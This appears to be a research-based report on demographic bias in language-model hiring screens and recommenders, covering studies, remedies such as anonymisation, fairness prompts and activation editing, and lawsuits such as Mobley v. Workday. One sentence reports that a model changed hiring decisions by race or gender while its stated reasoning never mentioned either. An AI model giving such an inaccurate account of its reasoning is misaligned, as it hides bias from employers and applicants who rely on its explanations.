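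An assistant may also influence writers who accept none of its suggestions. In a 2026 study in *Science Advances*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues had more than 2,500 people write short essays on issues such as the death penalty, some of them with autocomplete that favoured one side. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who saw the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, including those who accepted none of the text. About three-quarters of those who had AI support called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes one of the researchers as saying that telling people about the AI's bias, before or after, didn't help.

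That study measured political opinions, so it doesn't show that a recruiter's view of women or Black applicants would shift in the same way. But its findings make it risky to treat a heavily edited draft as free of the model's influence.

### When could human review work?

A reviewer who judges a candidate before seeing the model's answer has something to compare it with. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports a test of this order on a very different task. People decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. When it differed from theirs, they switched about 33% of the time. They kept their own answer the rest of the time, though the experiment can't show how much of that was due to answering first. In hiring, judging first would use up much of the time the model saves, unless reviewers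 did it only for a random sample of applicants.

Reviewers also need to see the candidates the model rejected, but seeing them isn't enough to prevent bias. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' study could read every résumé, including those the AI hadn't recommended, and still followed its bias. The study didn't test hiding the rejected candidates, so it doesn't show how much worse that would be.

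More time might also help, but none of these hiring experiments tested this. Wilson and colleagues gave everyone the same four minutes, about one minute per qualified résumé, to imitate the pressure of real screening.

Explanations from the model have had mixed results. Baumler and Daumé describe a study by Schoeffer and colleagues in which people guessed occupations from short biographies with a model's help. When the model highlighted the gendered words it had used, people disagreed with it more and countered stereotypes. When it highlighted words about the work itself, their decisions became more stereotyped than those of people working alone. This suggests that an explanation that looks sensible can make people more likely to accept a biased recommendation.

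Monitoring many decisions together could reveal a bias that no single reviewer would notice. Suppose a model favours white candidates on 74% of its shortlists, as in the moderate version of Wilson and colleagues' test. A reviewer who sees four shortlists would expect about three to favour white candidates. With a fair model, at least three of four would do so

(4 + 1) ÷ 16 = 31%

of the time, so the reviewer has no good reason to suspect anything. Over 100 shortlists, a fair model would favour white candidates on about 50, give or take 5, and a count of 74 would be almost impossible to explain by chance. None of these experiments tested whether showing reviewers such totals changes their decisions. The employer would have to record the model's recommendations separately from the final choices, because otherwise it couldn't tell whether a gap came from the model or from the people overruling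 it.

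## What reduces the bias, and what does each remedy cost?

Editing a model's internal representations has closed hiring gaps more reliably than deleting names or telling the model to be fair, but it requires access to those representations. Deleting names leaves other clues to a candidate's group in place, and fairness instructions work in some settings and fail in others. Some easier changes to the task, such as allowing ties, remove differences that the task itself created.

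### Removing names and other explicit cues

If an employer deletes names and pronouns from a file before a model reads it, they can't affect the model's output. But gendered phrases would stay in the file, and in the follow-up by Keita and colleagues, those phrases caused much of the gap in salary estimates.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models can identify ethnicity and gender from résumés without names. They wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 versions by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested one of four ethnic groups and one of two genders. On a scale where 1 means no mistakes, the models scored at least 0.92 for ethnicity and 0.91 for gender. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from the languages alone, but it needed several clues to identify gender. Its gender score rose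 from 0.47 with languages alone to 0.77 when activities were added, 0.86 when volunteering was added and 0.98 when hobbies were added.

An employer could also delete the languages from a résumé, but that might not hide the applicant's background. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave all 620 Australian résumés the same language line and varied only a passage about community involvement and interests. Open-weight models still identified the intended background 76% of the time on average. They were right every time when the cues were explicit and 9% to 69% of the time when the cues were subtle.

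A model that can infer someone's background doesn't necessarily act on it. When Chen and Xiao asked for suitability scores out of 100, the common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points. Tan and colleagues, however, found that Chinese men usually ranked at the top across their 18 models, and Malay or Indian women near the bottom. In head-to-head comparisons, the win rates of the best- and worst-placed groups differed by 6.5 percentage points on average. Comparing only the highest and lowest of eight groups exaggerates the gap, but chance can't easily explain why so many models ranked the groups similarly.

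Differences between the test candidates may explain part of the disagreement. Chen and Xiao wrote strong résumés that met every mandatory requirement, and most models shortlisted all of them, so those models could not show a gap between groups. Tan and colleagues gave their candidates small weaknesses and deliberately stereotyped hobbies and activities.

The timing of name removal also matters, because a résumé that a model wrote with the name in view can still reveal gender after the employer or applicant deletes the name. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had models write German résumés from 30 real job-matching profiles, using male and female names for each. They then deleted the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple word-based classifier could still identify which résumés had been written for a woman's name, with an accuracy of 83%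 for GPT-4o-mini, 88% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67% for Qwen 3 8B, compared with 50% for guessing. The most informative word was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. Classifiers could hardly distinguish résumés written for German names from those written for Turkish names.

Leaving the name out of the writing prompt would prevent this, but deleting it after the model has written the résumé would be too late. The study didn't test whether a screening model would treat the two kinds of résumé differently.

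Removing more of an applicant's file also removes more evidence. Volunteering can show relevant experience, and a second language can be useful even if the advertisement doesn't ask for it. In recommendation, a user's gender may carry some information about taste. In a test reported in *Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a film recommender put the right film in its top five 99 times in 5,000 attempts when it had the user's stated gender, and 88 times when gender was hidden. A drop that small could be due to chance.

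### Telling the model to be fair

Adding an instruction to avoid bias takes almost no effort and can be used with any model. In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (2026), Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro tested three such instructions on small versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. They gave each model ten jobs or news stories from a person's history and asked it to recommend five more. The neutral request called the person "this user", while the others used a pronoun or a phrase such as "a senior citizen".

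In three separate instructions, the researchers told the model that it was an unbiased recommender, asked it to reflect on possible biases, and told it to avoid bias by gender or age specifically. They measured how similar each group's list was to the neutral list. The table gives the difference in similarity between the groups with the most and least similar lists of jobs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

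| Cue and model | No instruction | Unbiased role | Reflect on bias | Avoid bias by this trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, Gemma | 0.571 | 0.366 | 0.467 | 0.360 |
| Age, Llama | 0.504 | 0.337 | 0.139 | 0.191 |
| Age, Mistral | 0.354 | 0.370 | 0.286 | 0.293 |
| Gender, Gemma | 0.061 | 0.167 | 0.173 | 0.180 |
| Gender, Llama | 0.077 | 0.158 | 0.121 | 0.027 |
| Gender, Mistral | 0.106 | 0.158 | 0.129 | 0.080 |

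The instructions narrowed the age gaps in eight of nine cases but widened the already small gender gaps in seven of nine. The paper's headline improvement of up to 74% comes from Llama's job recommendations by age, where the standard deviation between age groups fell from 0.208 to 0.054 when the prompt included an instruction to reflect on bias.

Along with that improvement, Llama's job suggestions became less like the jobs that users had actually applied for, though Rotar and colleagues describe accuracy as comparable overall. The average accuracy score across the four age groups fell from 0.41 to either 0.37 or 0.29. The exact figure is unclear because the paper's text and one of its tables match the accuracy scores to different instructions.

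As in the film tests, a cue can have a large effect even when the gap between groups is small. In the news test, the age gaps were close to zero because every age group's list shared almost nothing with the neutral list. A fairness instruction can also make a model overcorrect. When the prompt warned against gender bias and referred to the user as "her", the models recommended more stories about women's sport and achievements, while the lists for "him" and "them" hardly changed.

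In hiring, fairness instructions have failed when the prompt became more realistic. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, changed the names on real information-technology résumés and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. With a simple prompt, the gaps between groups were about 2 points or less. When the prompt also included a company's name, its locations and a description of its culture from its careers page, gaps of up to 12 points appeared in favour of Black and female candidates.

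Two of the four instructions explicitly ruled out favouring anyone by race, so the models didn't simply misread them as a request to help disadvantaged groups. The company's language about diversity didn't cause the gap either, because the gap stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted that language from Meta's description.

Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". The gap disappeared when the models first gave brief reasons, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. On 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed, but its stated reasoning never mentioned either. Tan and colleagues also found that asking for reasons reduced the gaps in some models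 and widened them in others.

These models are more than a year old, and *Minimal But Conditional* found very little bias in three current models, even with culture-fit language in the prompt. So newer models may be less fragile. But an employer can't rely on an instruction it has tested only with a short, generic prompt. It needs to test the instruction with its own company description, job advertisement and selection rule.

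### Editing the model's internal representations

Each layer of a language model represents each piece of text as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. If texts about two groups produce consistently different activations, researchers can find the direction of that difference and remove it from the activations. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender while the model was running, without retraining it.

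Suppose that an activation has only two numbers. The method then works like this:

1. Run the model on texts that suggest white people and on texts that suggest Black people, and average the activations for each. Say the averages are (5, 5) and (2, 1).
2. Subtract one average from the other to get (3, 4). This arrow has a length of 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, (0.6, 0.8). The real method also adjusts for how much each number normally varies, but assume here that both vary equally.
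3. Find how far each average lies along that direction. The white average is at (5 × 0.6) + (5 × 0.8) = 7, and the Black average is at (2 × 0.6) + (1 × 0.8) = 2. The neutral midpoint is 4.5.
4. Move every new activation along the direction until it reaches the midpoint.

Now take a résumé with a white-sounding name and an activation of (6, 3). Its position is (6 × 0.6) + (3 × 0.8) = 6, which is 1.5 past the midpoint, so the edit gives

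(6, 3) − 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5.1, 1.8).

With a Black-sounding name, the same résumé might have an activation of (4.2, 0.6). Its position is 3, which is 1.5 short of the midpoint, so the edit gives

(4.2, 0.6) + 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5.1, 1.8).

The later layers receive the same numbers for both names, so they can't treat the two candidates differently.

In the example, if the two activations also differed in another direction, part of the difference would remain after the edit. If the model represented years of experience partly along (0.6, 0.8), the edit would also erase some of that information. Moving activations to zero instead of the midpoint is even riskier, because it can produce values unlike any the model normally handles. When Karvonen and Marks tried this on Gemma 3 models, the models stopped giving valid answers.

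The researchers tested the midpoint edit on four open-weight models, applying it at every layer and every position in the text. It reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all. They had found the directions using short invented scenarios, so the edit's success on real résumés suggests it doesn't depend on one style of prompt. It also reduced the gap when the only clue to race was membership in the alumni network of a historically Black or a mostly white university.

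The next table gives two measures of possible drawbacks: the model's score on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam) and the share of candidates it accepted when the prompt included company details.

| Model | Exam score, before and after | Candidates accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
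| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, but the edit must also have made Gemma 3 12B more lenient in general. The model's overall acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points. Closing its 12-point race gap and 12-point gender gap entirely by accepting more white and male candidates would have raised that rate by at most 12 points. An employer would need to reset its cut-off after such an edit.

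An employer that rents a closed model from a vendor can't make the edit. The experiment also covered only race (Black and white candidates) and gender (men and women), so it doesn't show whether the method would remove the penalties for older or disabled applicants.

An edit can change a model's behavior without removing the information behind it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes a test on Llama 2 7B in which a common steering method made the model prefer words of the opposite gender 93% of the time. Yet a newly trained classifier could recover the original gender from the edited activations 99% of the time, compared with 78% before the edit. A more complex method cut this to 63%, but also reduced recovery of the person's profession by 6.7 points. The edits in this test moved activations towards the other gender instead of a midpoint, so the findings don't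 contradict the hiring results.

Steering can also remove a gender stereotype from generated text but leave a harmful claim. In *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026), a small Gemma model turned "Boys are careless" into a statement that people of all gender identities lack awareness and responsibility.

### Editing and retraining recommenders

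In *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters*, Cui, Wang and Ning (2026) used a similar method on a small Llama model that recommends films. They trained a classifier to guess a user's gender from the model's activations, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until the classifier could no longer guess well. They also gave the classifier extra features so it could find nonlinear patterns.

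When given one man and one woman, a classifier could tell which was which about 72% of the time before the edit and about 51% afterwards, hardly better than guessing. But the recommender also became less accurate. It ranked the right film first out of 100 candidates in 40% of tests, down from 58%.

Cui and colleagues then removed gender, age and occupation together and added adapters, which are small trainable parts that restore useful information. This left almost no trace of the three traits and brought the success rate back to 56%, so the adapters seem to recover most of the lost accuracy. But to check for bias, the researchers measured only how well a classifier could guess users' traits, so they didn't show that men and women got equally good recommendations.

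Li and colleagues changed the recommender itself. Their method estimates which training examples contribute most to a gap, then adjusts the model's parameters to roughly what they would have been without those examples. This took about an hour and a half, compared with 35 hours to train the original model and 59 for a competing method.

The saving in time is much clearer than the gain in fairness. When the prompt didn't mention gender, the gap between men's and women's hit rates fell from 0.83 to 0.81 percentage points for the top five films and from 0.93 to 0.58 for the top 20. When the prompt stated gender, the top-five gap almost disappeared, but the top-20 gap rose from 0.07 to 0.50. The model had only 110 to 113 top-five hits in 5,000 tests when gender was unstated, so a few users could produce changes of this size.

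### Changing the task

Some gaps arise because the model has to make a distinction that the evidence doesn't support. In one test by Chen and Xiao, models had to choose between two equally qualified candidates. Selection rates appeared to differ widely, with an impact ratio of 0.39, which would look like severe discrimination. When the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time, and the apparent discrimination disappeared. The forced choices had mostly reflected the order of the candidates and how complete their résumés looked.

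But a model that is allowed to declare a tie may not do so. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that most models picked one of two equally qualified candidates more than 10% of the time when they should have abstained. Allowing ties also means the employer has to decide what to do with tied candidates. It can interview them all or draw lots, which gives them equal chances.

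Scoring résumés can reveal small penalties that a yes-or-no answer can hide, but the rule for choosing whom to interview can magnify them. When Tan and colleagues scored 41 versions of each résumé, all with the same qualifications, a version got the top score for only about 30% of jobs on average. An employer that interviewed only the top scorers would reject many equally good people over a point or two. It could instead score each résumé several times to see how much the score usually varies, and treat scores within that range as equal. This takes more computing time and produces a longer shortlist.

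Structured criteria narrow what the model has to judge. The employer asks it whether a candidate's file shows each qualification the job requires, and where, instead of asking for an overall impression. A recruiter can then check each answer against the file. A vague criterion such as "polished communication" can still let dialect or class affect the result. The size of any benefit is unknown, because the audits described earlier didn't compare a checklist with an overall score.

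If the model compares candidates, the employer should also randomise their order, since a candidate's position in the list can affect the ranking. Shuffling stops the same group from repeatedly getting the worse position, but it doesn't make any single ranking more accurate. Averaging over several orders also makes each ranking more stable, but requires running the model several times.

A platform can re-rank a finished list to give some items or creators more exposure. Li and colleagues tested a method that penalises popular items. On film data, it raised the share of less popular films in the top five from 33% to 41%, but the number of hits, a measure of accuracy, fell from 110 to 51. On video-game data, hits also fell by about half, and the share of less popular games fell slightly instead of rising.

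This test grouped items by popularity, so it doesn't show the trade-offs of giving women or Black authors more visibility. Ma and colleagues point out that researchers rarely have data on creators' protected traits. A platform could sometimes act on a proxy for the trait. For example, if a ranker places older authors higher because it places news higher, the platform could limit the share of news without knowing anyone's age.

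### Equal treatment and equal selection rates

When applications differ only in the applicant's name, equal treatment and equal selection rates both require that the name not affect the result. They conflict when the groups' applications differ in other ways.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job. 40 applicants from group A and 30 from group B have a useful certificate, and the screen advances everyone who has it. Swapping the applicants' names doesn't change who advances, so the screen treats otherwise identical applicants the same. But the selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.75.

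To advance 35 people from each group, the employer would have to reject five people in group A who have the certificate and advance five in group B who don't. It would then reject a person in group A without the certificate but might advance someone in group B whose application is identical apart from their group. The employer could satisfy both aims by ignoring the certificate, but it would lose any information the certificate gives about how well people can do the job.

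The case for equal treatment is that applicants are individuals, so no one should lose a place because other members of their group did well. Cui and colleagues apply a strict version of this idea to recommendations, requiring that a person get the same results whatever their demographic label. They add that comparisons between groups become unreliable when one group is much smaller than another.

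The case for equal rates is that an application isn't a neutral record of ability. If women got less credit for the same work in their last job, or if group B couldn't afford the course that leads to the certificate, a screen that treats identical applications the same passes on that disadvantage.

Each measure can miss a bias that the other reveals, so an employer shouldn't rely on either alone. Some models fail on both measures. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* found selection rates that favoured minority groups even among equally qualified candidates, possibly because of overcorrection.

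Knowing where a gap between groups comes from helps in deciding whether to close it. *PopResume* (2026) proposes a way to find out, using résumés that preserve the natural links between group membership and other traits. The method separates the part of a gap that comes through qualifications from the part that comes through demographic proxies. An employer could then keep a difference due to a certificate the job needs and remove one due to hobbies. But people still have to decide which features count as qualifications and which as proxies. A career break, for example, might mean that someone's skills are out of date, or only that she had a child.

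It makes sense for most employers to first make sure that names and other irrelevant cues don't change the result, and then to re-examine their criteria if selection rates are unequal. If another criterion predicts performance equally well and produces a smaller gap between groups, the employer can switch to it without treating identical applicants differently.

### Monitoring real outcomes

A test before launch can't show how a screen will treat the people who actually apply, and a new model version or a small change to the prompt can alter the results. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend watching for changes in bias after deployment. To do this, a deployer has to keep:

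- the model version, prompt and settings, and the date of any change
- the job advertisement and the application exactly as the model received it
- the model's score or answer, the order of the candidates and the cut-off
- the recruiter's decision, separately from the model's recommendation, and the reason for any disagreement
- what happened later, such as an interview, an offer or a withdrawal
- the applicant's self-reported group, in a separate file that neither the model nor the recruiter can see.

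Without the original file, the deployer can't rerun the decision with the applicant's name changed to check for bias. Keeping these records creates a privacy risk. Some applicants won't state their race or disability, and those who do may differ from those who don't.

The impact ratio is less reliable for small groups. Suppose a fair screen has a true selection rate of 20% for everyone, and group A is so large that its observed rate is almost exactly 20%. If 20 people from group B apply, four would advance on average. If three or fewer do, the impact ratio falls below 0.80, which happens by chance about 41% of the time. With 500 applicants from group B, the ratio would fall below 0.80 only about 1% of the time.

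A small sample can also hide real bias. If group B's true rate were 14%, giving a ratio of 0.70, the screen would still pass the four-fifths test in about 30% of samples of 20. Checking every month makes false alarms more likely, because a fair screen with 20 group B applicants a month would almost certainly fail at least once a year.

The deployer can combine data from several months, or from several similar jobs that use the same screen, and report the margin of error with each ratio. Combining different groups is riskier, because counting Black men together with Black women can hide a penalty for the men.

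Name-swap tests on the stored applications avoid much of this problem. The deployer can run every file under names from every group, so even if only 20 Black people applied, it can test the effect of a Black name on hundreds of real files. It should repeat the test whenever the model or prompt changes. The test can't detect a penalty triggered by a career gap or a hobby, so the deployer also needs the outcome records, even if collecting enough of them takes a year.

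## Which real hiring systems have been challenged, and what has been shown?

*Mobley v. Workday*, the leading case on AI in hiring, began in February 2023, but no court has yet ruled on whether Workday's screening software is biased. The clearest evidence of bias in real hiring software comes from two older, simpler systems that did not use modern language models. In two newer disputes, one about a deaf applicant's interview and the other about secret scoring of applicants, the complainants could win without proving that any software scores one group lower than another.

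### An age rule and an abandoned résumé model

iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. In 2022 the EEOC sued, alleging that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that more than 200 qualified applicants lost out. According to the EEOC, one applicant sent two applications that were identical except for the date of birth, and only the younger version got an interview. iTutorGroup settled in 2023 for $365,000 and denied wrongdoing, so no court ruled on the claim.

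That applicant had run a correspondence audit with a single pair of applications. One pair can expose a fixed age limit because such a rule produces the same result every time, but bias in a model that learns from examples is harder to detect.

Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had built an experimental model to rate job applicants from one to five stars, training it on résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. The model marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers corrected it for these terms but couldn't be sure it wouldn't find other proxies for gender, and Amazon dropped the project. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The report therefore shows that the model learned a bias, but not that any woman was turned down for a job because of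 it.

### Can a vendor be liable?

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none of them. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) sets out his allegations. He says one employer rejected him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, and another turned him down for a job whose requirements matched the contract work he was already doing there. His résumé listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, which could serve as a proxy for both race and age.

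The early rulings centred on Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from the job posting and the application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers can turn it off. The case now also covers Spotlight, which rates how well an application fits a job, and Fetch, which suggests people for open jobs. Workday could offer both after buying HiredScore in 2024. The court orders don't establish whether any of these features uses a modern language model, so laboratory audits of chat models are a poor guide to how these features behave.

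Federal discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies. Workday wasn't the employer that rejected Mobley, and it argued that it wasn't an employment agency either. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because he hadn't shown that Workday was an employment agency. According to Proskauer, he argued a month later that Workday was the employers' agent.

In July 2024 Lin accepted that theory. The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer, and appeals courts elsewhere have held that a company becomes such an agent when an employer gives it work that employers traditionally do. Rejecting applicants is such work, and Mobley alleges that Workday's software does it. If he is right, Workday itself can be liable. Lin contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and then rejects everyone over 40. The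 spreadsheet's maker wouldn't be liable, because its program takes no part in the decision.

Workday replied that the statutes mention agents only to make employers liable for what their agents do. Lin tested this with a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly rejects every applicant who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination, so nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be liable as an agent. The wording of the statutes is a stronger argument for agent liability than this example, because the claims that survived allege disparate impact. Those claims don't require intent, so an employer could be liable for the tool's effects without knowing about them.

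Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects isn't the same as intending them. She also permanently rejected the employment-agency theory, since Workday allegedly screens people who have already applied rather than finding candidates for employers.

### What surviving dismissal establishes

In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the lawyer Bussing explains that a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes the allegations are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy. Judge Lin found it plausible that Workday's tools had a disparate impact, but she did not find that they actually had one. She based this on Mobley's long run of rejections, their timing, his claims about biased training data, and research that included Amazon's abandoned model.

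A run of rejections is weak evidence by itself. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that Workday Recruiting handled more than 356 million applications in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is

27 ÷ 356 = 7.6%

of applications. If every application had that chance, someone would fail 100 times in a row about once in 2,700 tries. With half that chance, it would happen about 2% of the time. Among so many applicants there will be plenty of long losing streaks, and the people who have them are the likeliest to sue.

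The 1:50 a.m. rejection suggests that a computer made the decision, but it doesn't show which rule the computer applied. The employer might have told the software to reject anyone without a certain qualification. Workday would then be in the same position as the spreadsheet maker.

### The age claims

In May 2025 Lin let the age claims go forward as a collective action, which people with the same complaint can choose to join. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs through Workday since 24 September 2020. To qualify, they must have been scored, sorted, ranked or screened by Workday's AI but not recommended, and either the employer must have received that result or Workday must have rejected them automatically.

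Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the test a "low bar". Mobley had to make substantial allegations that one practice affected everyone in the group. The only direct consequence of meeting the test was that applicants would be notified of the case. Lin decided that older applicants could argue together about how Workday's AI affected them, but left that question to be answered later.

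Lin also left open what counts as a recommendation. Workday said it recommends nobody, but Lin thought a "low" match could amount to a refusal to recommend. Whether a "fair" or "good" match also counts as a refusal will affect who belongs in the collective and how large any gap looks, since an impact ratio depends on the cut-off.

The table shows how much each stage of the case can settle.

| Stage | Question for the judge or jury | Position in December 2026 |
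|---|---|---|
| Motion to dismiss | If the allegations are true, could Workday be liable? | Yes, on most of the remaining claims |
| Preliminary certification | Do the allegations describe one practice affecting the whole group? | Yes, for age |
| Decertification and class certification | Does the evidence justify hearing the claims together? | Hearing on 9 March 2027 |
| Decision on the merits | Did the tools cause an unlawful disparity? | Not reached |

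### The rulings of 2026

Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Lin rejected this argument in March 2026, HR Dive reports, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday had earlier cited decisions by two appeals courts elsewhere in the country that support its reading. The age claims could therefore still fail on appeal, regardless of how the software affects older applicants.

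On 22 June Lin mostly refused to dismiss the latest version of the complaint. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law couldn't protect people who live and seek work outside the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that Lin focused on where Workday acted. The plaintiffs allege that the company designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Under state law, an agent can be directly liable for its own conduct.

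Lin also kept a disability claim about proxies. One plaintiff, Jill Hughes, alleges that hiring algorithms can pick up signs of illness, such as medical leave, and screen people out because of them. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants without deciding whether the software disadvantages them, because the plaintiff hadn't asked permission to add the claim.

Workday calls the claims false. "Our technology looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits," it said in a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). This would be a good answer to a claim of disparate treatment, but it doesn't rule out disparate impact, which can arise from the way software treats career gaps or listed skills. Workday also says that it tests its products rigorously and that employers make the hiring decisions.

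### Workday's attempt to break up the case

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings.

Workday mainly argues that, for most of those 15,000 people, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It adds that two different companies built the three features, using different training data, and that each customer chooses whether and how to use them. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused any disparity.

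According to Workday, the plaintiffs' statements describe applications to 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. If that count is right, only about 18% of these employers used the features, which is a serious problem for a collective defined by AI scoring.

Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both sets of employers. This is much weaker evidence in its favour. If a feature cut older applicants' chance of an interview from 5% to 4%, nearly every application would still fail in both sets, and statements from people who joined a lawsuit over rejections would hardly reveal the difference.

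If Lin grants the motion, the 15,000 would have to pursue their age claims individually (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), and few people would find that worth the cost. A ruling either way wouldn't establish whether the software is biased.

### A deaf applicant's video interview

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups filed a complaint with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the EEOC against Intuit, a financial software company, and HireVue, which sells video-interview software. They filed it on behalf of an Indigenous, deaf Intuit employee who wanted a promotion. According to the complaint, Intuit refused her request for human captioning in an automated interview, denied her the promotion, and advised her to practise "active listening". The ACLU argues that speech recognition works less well for deaf speakers and for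 some dialects, so software that scores a transcript could rate these speakers lower.

The companies dispute the facts. HireVue said Intuit hadn't used its AI-based assessment in this interview, and Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants. If HireVue is right, an AI score can't be why the woman was denied the promotion, but Intuit might still have broken the law by refusing captions. The complaint asks an agency to investigate and isn't a finding. The records of this one interview could settle much of the dispute, while proving the claims in Mobley requires data on thousands of people.

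### The case over secret scores

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik filed *Kistler v. Eightfold* in a California state court on 20 January 2026, and Eightfold moved the case to federal court in March, according to AI CERTs. Their claims rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act and aren't about discrimination. The 1970 law regulates companies that compile reports on people for lenders, employers and others. An employer that plans to reject someone because of such a report must first give them a copy.

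The plaintiffs argue that an Eightfold Match Score is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), according to ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026). Eightfold's own employees compared this product with general language models. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports an allegation that Eightfold labels applicants with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before anyone reads their applications, without the required disclosures or consent. The complaint also accuses Eightfold of scraping personal data on more than a billion workers, according to Bloomberg Government.

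In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that the law doesn't apply to software that analyses information people provide for an employer's internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). Much may depend on where the data came from. Software that reads only the application looks like an employer's own tool, but adding material from elsewhere makes the company look more like a credit bureau. National Law Review also raises a possible exemption for information about a person's direct dealings with whoever makes the report.

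In October, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described the case against Eightfold as a test of this theory. If the plaintiffs win, applicants could see and dispute their scores. But one person's score can't show a gap between groups, and Eightfold could lose even if its scores are fair.

### Why outsiders rarely get the data

To test a deployed screening tool for disparate impact, an outsider needs to know who applied, which group each applicant belongs to, how the software rated them and what happened next. Applicants know only about their own applications, and often don't know that an employer used AI. Employers hold the hiring records. The vendor may store those records on its servers, but its contracts can restrict what it does with them.

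In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday give the plaintiffs suing it its customers' applicant data. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Beeler found that Workday didn't legally control the data. Its contracts let it release a customer's data under a court order, but she found that this didn't give it a right to obtain the data on demand. Some of the customers that the plaintiffs approached had told them to ask Workday instead. Beeler encouraged the two sides to negotiate a solution.

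Six months later, Workday cited the missing age data as a reason to break up the collective. Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation year could stand in for age when identifying people to notify. Graduation year could also help with the analysis, though it would inevitably put some applicants in the wrong age group. Suppose a screen advances 20% of younger applicants and 15% of older ones, and 10% of the people in each labelled group belong in the other. The measured rates would be 19.5% and 15.5%, which would raise the impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.79 but leave the gap visible.

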